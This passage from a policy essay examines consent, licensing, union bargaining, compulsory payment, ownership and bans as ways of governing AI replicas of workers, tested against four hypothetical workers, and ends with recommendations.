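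### Resignation, sale, bankruptcy and death

A worker who resigns can refuse more freely because she no longer fears losing her job, but by then the company already has the replica. Her resignation does not normally end the company's licence to use it unless the contract says so. In Europe, the employer would have to reconsider its legal ground, because it could hardly argue that it needs the replica to carry out an employment contract that has ended. It could still claim a legitimate interest in her knowledge, and she could object.

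If someone buys all the shares in a worker's employer, the same company still holds the licence to her replica, so she may have no new chance to refuse. If the buyer takes only the replica, the outcome usually depends on whether the contract allows transfers. Hollywood actors have more protection, because a studio that sells a replica generally remains responsible for it unless the buyer formally accepts the union's agreement.

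A company's bankruptcy can weaken its contract with a worker. American bankruptcy law generally overrides a clause that ends a contract merely because the other side has gone bankrupt, though it makes exceptions for some contracts that cannot be transferred without consent. A licence that expires on a fixed date, or that requires permission for each use, is safer because it doesn't depend on such a clause. Lovo's bankruptcy left it unclear what would happen to its voice models, even though two of the actors were already suing the company.

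A dead person cannot withdraw consent, so someone else must have the power to do so. SAG-AFTRA advises the representatives of dead actors, usually their estates, to join the registers kept by states such as California, because producers are likely to check them. It also planned a system for members to leave instructions about their replicas. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, but EU countries can make their own rules, and France lets people leave instructions about their data. In most cases, then, an office worker's family would have to rely on her contract.

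### The case for irrevocable licences

Buyers have a good reason to want a licence that nobody can cancel. Suppose a game company spends $300,000 building a character around an actor's voice clone. If she can withdraw just before release, she can demand almost $300,000 to stay, because replacing her would cost the company that much. A company that expects this will offer her less at the start or use an invented voice. Film investors face the same risk on a larger scale, since one actor's withdrawal could make a finished film impossible to sell.

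Kyi and colleagues accept part of this argument, even though they want companies to ask workers to renew their consent. They say a worker's later refusal should not oblige a company to remove her work from systems it has already trained. The GDPR also protects past use to some extent, because withdrawing consent doesn't make the company's earlier use of her data unlawful.

A buyer can have certainty about a finished product without a permanent right to make new ones. A game company could keep selling recorded dialogue after an actor withdraws consent, but lose the right to put her clone in a sequel. This compromise is harder to apply when the clone improvises with players, because every conversation is new. The company might need a notice period long enough to replace her, or compensation if she leaves early. Game companies already accept some uncertainty, since actors can suspend consent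 to new material during a strike.

A buyer could also pay more for a licence that can't be cancelled. That would be fair if both sides could estimate what the licence was worth, but the man behind the voice assistant sold permanent rights before he understood how the company would use his voice. A fixed-term licence would have protected the company's investment during the term and given him a date to renegotiate.

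In Europe, a company cannot make a worker's consent to the use of her personal data irrevocable, even by paying her. A buyer that needs certainty would have to rely on a contract as its legal ground instead, and show that the replica is necessary for what the two sides agreed. A voice company could often do that, but Maria's insurer probably could not.

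## What consent rules should govern replicas of workers?

Most proposals for governing replicas start from consent, but they differ on what a worker should be able to do with it. Record companies want people to be able to sell the rights to their voice and likeness outright, while some legal scholars would forbid the sale. Other proposals would have a union bargain over consent, pay workers for the use of their replicas without asking for their consent, or make each worker the owner of her replica. Lawmakers could also ban some uses even if workers agree to them.

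### A minimum standard

In 2024 the ethicists John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a minimum standard for "digital duplicates", by which they mean partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreations of real people. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, break the standard into five conditions. Creating and using a duplicate is permissible if:

1. the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
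2. it does at least some good;
3. people who deal with it know what it is;
4. its makers take appropriate steps to reduce harm and risk;
5. there is no reason to think the situation requires the real person.

A duplicate is permissible if it meets all five conditions. The wording leaves open whether a duplicate that fails one of them is always wrong.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh applied the standard to AI replicas of Holocaust survivors and found the first two conditions harder to meet than they seem. They ask whether someone can withdraw consent later, and whether being copied might be something nobody can truly consent to, like slavery. They also doubt that a very small benefit is enough, because AI systems harm the environment and depend on data workers who may face poor working conditions.

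The second condition has another weakness for replicas of workers, because it counts a benefit no matter who receives it. A replica that saved an insurer $1 million could meet the condition even if the assessor it copied earned nothing from it. The standard also doesn't cover pooled models, which don't replicate any particular person.

The fifth condition rules out more than it seems to. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran an advertisement in which a father asked its chatbot to help his daughter write to her favourite athlete. Google withdrew it after complaints that a fan letter should come from the fan. A manager's twin that told an employee that they were being made redundant would invite the same complaint, even if the manager had agreed to be copied and the twin disclosed that it was a replica.

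Danaher's blog post, Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* (2024), notes that employers were already proposing to copy their staff, and concludes that the risks of duplicates are significant and hard to reduce. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* argues that ethical conditions need enforceable legal rights behind them. The proposals differ mainly over what those rights should be, and they look quite different depending on who is being copied. Four workers make useful test cases:

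- A film actor plays a hotel receptionist for a studio that has signed the SAG-AFTRA agreement, and the studio scans her.
- A freelance voice artist records scripts for a software company for $400, without a lawyer or a union.
- A call-centre agent's calls go into a pooled model with those of her colleagues.
- A psychologist's clinic wants to build a replica with her face and voice from three years of recorded sessions.

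### Selling a likeness, or only licensing it

Universal Music Group, a record company, wants people to be able to transfer a right over their replicas, as they can a copyright, "so that enforcement may be delegated". The International Trademark Association also wants the right to be freely transferable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, a 2024 report that recommends a federal law on replicas, discusses both positions.

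Universal has a point about enforcement. A voice artist who earns $400 from a job can hardly pay for a lawsuit, but an agency that had bought the rights of 500 artists could search for unauthorised clones and sue. She might also earn more by selling all her rights than by granting a two-year licence. But the agency would own the rights it was protecting, and it could license her voice for advertisements she would have refused.

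Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is the best-known critic of transferable rights. "No one should own another person," she told a House subcommittee in February 2024, according to Popp's interview with her, *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?* She illustrated the danger of transferring these rights with a hypothetical about Taylor Swift's first record label, according to *House Hearing on AI Takes Seriously the Dangers of Transferring Rights*, from Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity.

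Some people might want to sell their likenesses. Rothman answers that the law already stops people from selling their votes or committing themselves to permanent servitude. The comparison with servitude is loose, since someone who has sold her likeness can still leave her job. Rothman's practical argument is more persuasive. She told Popp that a studio could demand the rights to an actor's replica as a condition of a part. A new property right would then give the studio something more to demand. During the 2023 actors' strike, Rothman had already warned in *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI* that a publicity right without limits on transfer would leave people more exposed to exploitation.

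The U.S. Copyright Office recommended letting people license their replicas but not sell the right to control them. It sees this right as a mixture of property and privacy, and notes that people can waive their privacy rights but can almost never transfer them outright. It also suggested limiting licences to five or ten years unless a union had negotiated them. When a licence expired, the two sides could agree a new one, and the worker might by then be better known and have more bargaining power.

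When a licence ended, only new uses would have to stop. In the Office's example, a record label that had licensed a singer's replica could go on selling the recordings it had made but could not make more. The NO FAKES bill takes the same approach and limits licences to ten years. Rothman (2025), in *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, objects that this limit is weaker than it appears, because the company keeps whatever it made during the licence. She also fears courts might accept "in audio-visual works" as a reasonably specific description of a use. The Senate committee has since dealt with another of her complaints, that agents could sign for adults without their knowledge.

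The distinction between old and new uses works well for songs and films. It has more effect on a station announcer's clone or a psychologist's replica, because almost everything these produce is new, and the company would have to switch them off when the licence ended. The length of the licence therefore matters most for replicas that keep producing new material, and ten years seems too long for them. The U.S. Copyright Office itself cites a California law that stops employers from enforcing most personal service contracts after seven years, and workers under those contracts at least know what work they have agreed to do.

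A personal right would help the voice artist most, because the actor already has similar terms through her union. It would help the psychologist against strangers who impersonate her. The American Medical Association's *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval* supports the bill because people already use AI to impersonate trusted voices and promote unproven treatments. But the psychologist's clinic could still ask her for a ten-year licence on her first day. The call-centre agent would gain nothing, because nobody can recognise her in the pooled model.

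### Consent through a union

The case for collective consent is strongest for the call-centre agent. In the example of ten interchangeable agents, bargaining together raised each one's likely payment from about $500 to about $50,000.

In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and that unions give them the power to respond. It points out that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. The institute is not a neutral source, as it published the brief with three other groups, including an institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. But the actors' agreements support its claim. SAG-AFTRA won the rule that a studio can't ask for consent to future uses when it hires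 someone, a protection that neither California's statute nor the NO FAKES bill provides.

Most private-sector workers in the United States have no union. The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form one. Its earlier report, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also suggests clarifying that workers have a right to bargain over AI. This would be useful because SAG-AFTRA told its members that American law is unclear about which uses of AI employers must bargain over.

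Freelance voice artists might be left out even if workers had a stronger right to bargain. American competition law generally prevents self-employed people from setting prices together. The PRO Act would change who counts as self-employed, according to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, but it does not include sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. A sectoral agreement for voice work could bind a software company that had never dealt with a union. For now, Rothman points out, even SAG-AFTRA members lack protection when they work for companies that have not signed the union's agreements, or when they signed away rights before they joined.

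Also, a union can consent only for workers. If the psychologist's union agreed to let the clinic train a replica on her sessions, her clients would still have to decide for themselves whether to consent.

### Payment without permission

Another approach would let companies copy workers without their consent, as long as the workers are paid. The United States has a similar rule for music. Once a song's owner has released it, anyone can record their own version without the songwriter's permission if they pay a rate set by public officials. Under such a rule, the call centre company could train its model on every agent's calls but would have to pay every agent.

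For pooled models, this would prevent any one agent from blocking a useful system by refusing. It would also prevent agents from undercutting one another, because the rate would be the same for all. Suppose officials set the rate at 10 per cent of what the model is worth to the company. If the ten agents' model were worth $1 million, they would share $100,000, or $10,000 each. That is a fifth of what each might win by bargaining together, but twenty times what each might get alone.

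The rate would be hard to set because the company knows what the model is worth and has a reason to understate it. Officials could instead charge a fixed amount for each hour of recorded calls, which would be easier to check but might have little to do with the model's value.

Payment without permission would be a bad rule for recognisable replicas. It would oblige the actor to accept a fee for a scene she had turned down and the voice artist to accept one for an advertisement she found repugnant. It would also let payment to a psychologist settle the matter for her clients. Workers also want more than money. Kyi and colleagues trace the demand for "consent, credit and compensation" to Monica Boța-Moisin, who coined the phrase in 2017 in a campaign to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property. They also cite research in which creative workers gave up some pay to have their names on their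 work.

### Owning the replica

If a worker owned her replica, a company would have to ask her each time it wanted to use it. Jurcys and colleagues defend such ownership, and Bloor Research applies it to its own staff. Ownership suits the voice artist best. She could have her voice cloned, keep the clone on a system she controlled and charge for each script, much as an actor can license a replica she commissions herself.

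Legal ownership of a replica would be worth much less if the replica ran only on someone else's system. Binker Cosen describes how control passes to the platform after a person signs up. The platform may take care over consent at the start, for example by asking the person to read a statement aloud, but it then decides what the replica may say, how much access costs and how long it keeps the data. People can usually export the clips a replica has made but not the replica itself. Some platforms also make them choose between allowing general training on their data and losing the replica. A law on ownership would therefore have to give the worker a usable copy of the replica and let her refuse general training without losing it.

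The psychologist could not simply take her replica to a new clinic, because it would contain what her clients had told her. The call-centre agent could not extract her part of a pooled model. She and her colleagues could own shares in it, but they would have to organise first, and once organised they could bargain for payment without owning shares. If each owned only her own data, they would undercut one another again.

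### Banning some uses

A ban protects people who can't safely refuse and doesn't rely on them to enforce it. Illinois already forbids licensed therapists from letting AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients, so the psychologist's clinic could not pressure her into allowing it. During strikes, SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film agreement similarly bars studios from using replicas that need consent. The U.S. Copyright Office supports criminal liability for sexual deepfakes, though these cause harm because the person never consented.

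Rothman also wants the law to protect the audience. She told Popp that the legal test should be whether the person authorised the particular use and whether that use deceives the public. A clone of the voice artist could be used with her permission and still deceive listeners into believing she was speaking. A label would usually solve this without a ban, and would also meet Danaher and Nyholm's third condition.

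Bans override workers who would have agreed to the use, and prevent anyone from being paid for it. The psychologist might want a replica to reassure clients at three in the morning, and some clients might prefer it to nothing. Bans are therefore easiest to justify when the use could seriously harm someone other than the worker, or when an employer could punish a refusal so easily that consent would mean little.

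### How the rules compare

The table gives the results for the four workers. It assumes that the actor has a union and the voice artist does not.

| Rule | Who can refuse? | Who is paid? | What happens when she leaves? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable property right | Actor, voice artist and psychologist, until they sell | The same three, perhaps only once | The buyer keeps the right | The buyer, in its own interest |
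| Personal right with short licences | Actor, voice artist and psychologist, at each renewal | The same three, if they can negotiate a fee | The licence runs until it expires | The worker, if she can afford to sue |
| Collective consent | Actor; agent and psychologist if they have a union | Everyone the agreement covers | It depends on the agreement | The union |
| Payment without permission | Nobody | All four | Payments continue while the company uses the replica or model | A public or collecting body, if companies keep records |
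| Worker ownership | Actor and voice artist; psychologist only with her clients' agreement | Whoever can license her replica | She takes it, without confidential material | The worker, if she controls the copy |
| Ban on some uses | Nobody has to | Nobody | The ban still applies | A regulator or union |

No single rule protects all four workers. Three of the rules give the voice artist a way to refuse, but none of the three helps a call-centre agent without a union much. A rule that requires payment but not permission would help the agent, but it would take away the other three workers' right to refuse. This suggests using one rule for replicas that identify a person and another for pooled models.

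The worker herself should have to agree to each described use of a recognisable replica of her, and she should not be able to sell the underlying right. Her employer should have to ask for consent after hiring her, in a document she signs separately. A licence for a replica that keeps producing new material could last about three years, and a licence given to an employer should stop covering new uses when she leaves. These rules should cover text-based twins of named employees, which the Copyright Office's proposal and the NO FAKES bill omit. They should not give anyone a right over a style or method that others need to learn.

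Union agreements should be able to replace these terms only with equally protective ones. California's law and the NO FAKES bill set no such condition. A simple equivalence test would keep SAG-AFTRA's system in place without letting an employer use a compliant union to evade the law.

A company should have to tell workers before it trains a pooled model on their combined records, and bargain with their union if they have one. For workers without a union, a right to payment is a reasonable substitute for bargaining. It would give them less than a good union could, but more than they have now.

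The psychologist's case requires her permission, her clients' permission, and a ban on uses that would endanger them. Her consent can't replace her clients' permission or the ban, and paying her would make her consent less trustworthy, because she would be paid for agreeing to share her clients' secrets.

All of these rules depend on workers finding out that a company has copied them. Binker Cosen points out that someone who suspects a company of keeping her data usually needs access to its internal systems to prove it, and typically gets that access only if her lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss. Lehrman and Sage's claim over training initially failed at that stage. Companies should therefore have to record whose work they used for each replica or model and tell those people on request. If a company kept no records, a court could presume that it had used the worker's material.

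The U.S. Copyright Office also recommends awarding fixed damages and legal fees, to help people who can't prove a financial loss or afford a lawyer. This would matter most to the voice artist. But the Office would hold companies liable only if they actually knew that a replica was unauthorised. An employer that built a twin from its own files could hardly claim not to know whom it had copied, but a customer who bought a clone from a website often could.

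### Would strict consent slow useful tools?

Consent rules would certainly cause some delay. A long dispute over consent would have postponed the gains to novices and customers from the support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. Film studios make a related argument about the cost of contracts. The Motion Picture Association favours broad freedom to license replicas, and its lawyer, Benjamin Sheffner (2024), told senators that it would be "highly incongruous" to require a lawyer or union for licensing a replica, which he considered much lower-stakes than other decisions.

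Requiring a lawyer for every licence, as Rothman proposes, might lose a voice artist small jobs, because a lawyer could easily cost more than the $400 she earns from one. She would still need protection, and limits that nobody can waive, such as a three-year maximum, would provide it without a lawyer. The law could also exempt small corrections, as California's does.

For pooled models, bargaining once with a union would take less time than asking hundreds of workers separately for consent. It might also produce a better tool, because workers who expect a share of the gains have less reason to hide what they know. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, which uses Deutsche Telekom as a case study, argues that stronger worker rights encourage companies to use AI to add to employees' skills instead of replacing them. The example suggests that worker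 power and AI can coexist, though one company can't show how most employers would respond.

### Would companies copy nobody instead?

Strict rules for recognisable replicas make alternatives such as invented voices more attractive. Suppose an advertiser can use the voice artist's clone for $2,000 or an invented voice for $200. It will choose the invented voice unless the clone is worth at least $1,800 more to it. A star's voice may be worth that, but an unknown artist's probably won't be. In 2024 clones still sounded more human than invented voices, which gave companies a reason to pay for a real person. If invented voices have since caught up, companies have less reason to do so, and adding to the cost of paperwork will lose artists work.

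One response is to charge producers for using synthetic performers too. The 2025 commercials contracts already do this when a synthetic performer appears alongside a human principal performer. A law could extend the charge to casts with no humans and send the money to performers' pension and health funds, since no individual has earned it. The charge should apply only where the producer would otherwise have hired someone. A charity that uses an invented voice because it could not afford to record a video any other way would be exempt, since it has not taken anybody's job.

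Requiring companies to pay workers when their calls are used to train AI would reduce the incentive to switch from twins to pooled models, because the company would owe money either way. The duty to pay would have to fall on whoever collects the calls and trains on them. Otherwise, an employer could avoid it by handing its recordings to an AI supplier.

A company could still replace an agent with a general model that was never trained on its staff's work. No consent rule can help her then, because the company has copied nothing of hers. She needs the protection owed to anyone who loses a job, such as better unemployment insurance, the subject of the first brief in the Economic Policy Institute's series. Weakening consent rules would not help her either, and would make it cheaper to copy the voice artist.

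### Can a union consent for someone who objects?

An American union negotiates for every employee in its bargaining unit, including those who voted against the union. If call-center agents voted 60 to 40 percent to let the company train a model on their calls, the calls of the 40 percent who voted no could still be used.

The rules should require both collective and individual consent for recognisable replicas, as SAG-AFTRA's film agreement does, because a union majority can't agree to an actor's scan on her behalf.

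An agent who objects to a pooled model should be able to withhold her calls before training starts, without losing pay for her ordinary work. Her refusal probably won't prevent the model from being built or save her job, but she would not have to help build something she thinks is wrong.

Too many refusals could block a deal that the others wanted. In the ten-agent example, the company needs chats from six people, so five refusals would cost each of the remaining five about $50,000. The group must also decide whether people who refuse should share the money. Giving them a full share would tempt everyone to refuse and let others contribute. But if they received nothing, only agents who could afford to lose $50,000 would be free to refuse.

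The union could split the payment so that everyone whose job the model affects gets $40,000 and those who supply their chats get $10,000 more. An agent who refused would then give up $10,000, which is enough to discourage people from refusing just to avoid the trouble, but someone with a firm objection would still receive $40,000.
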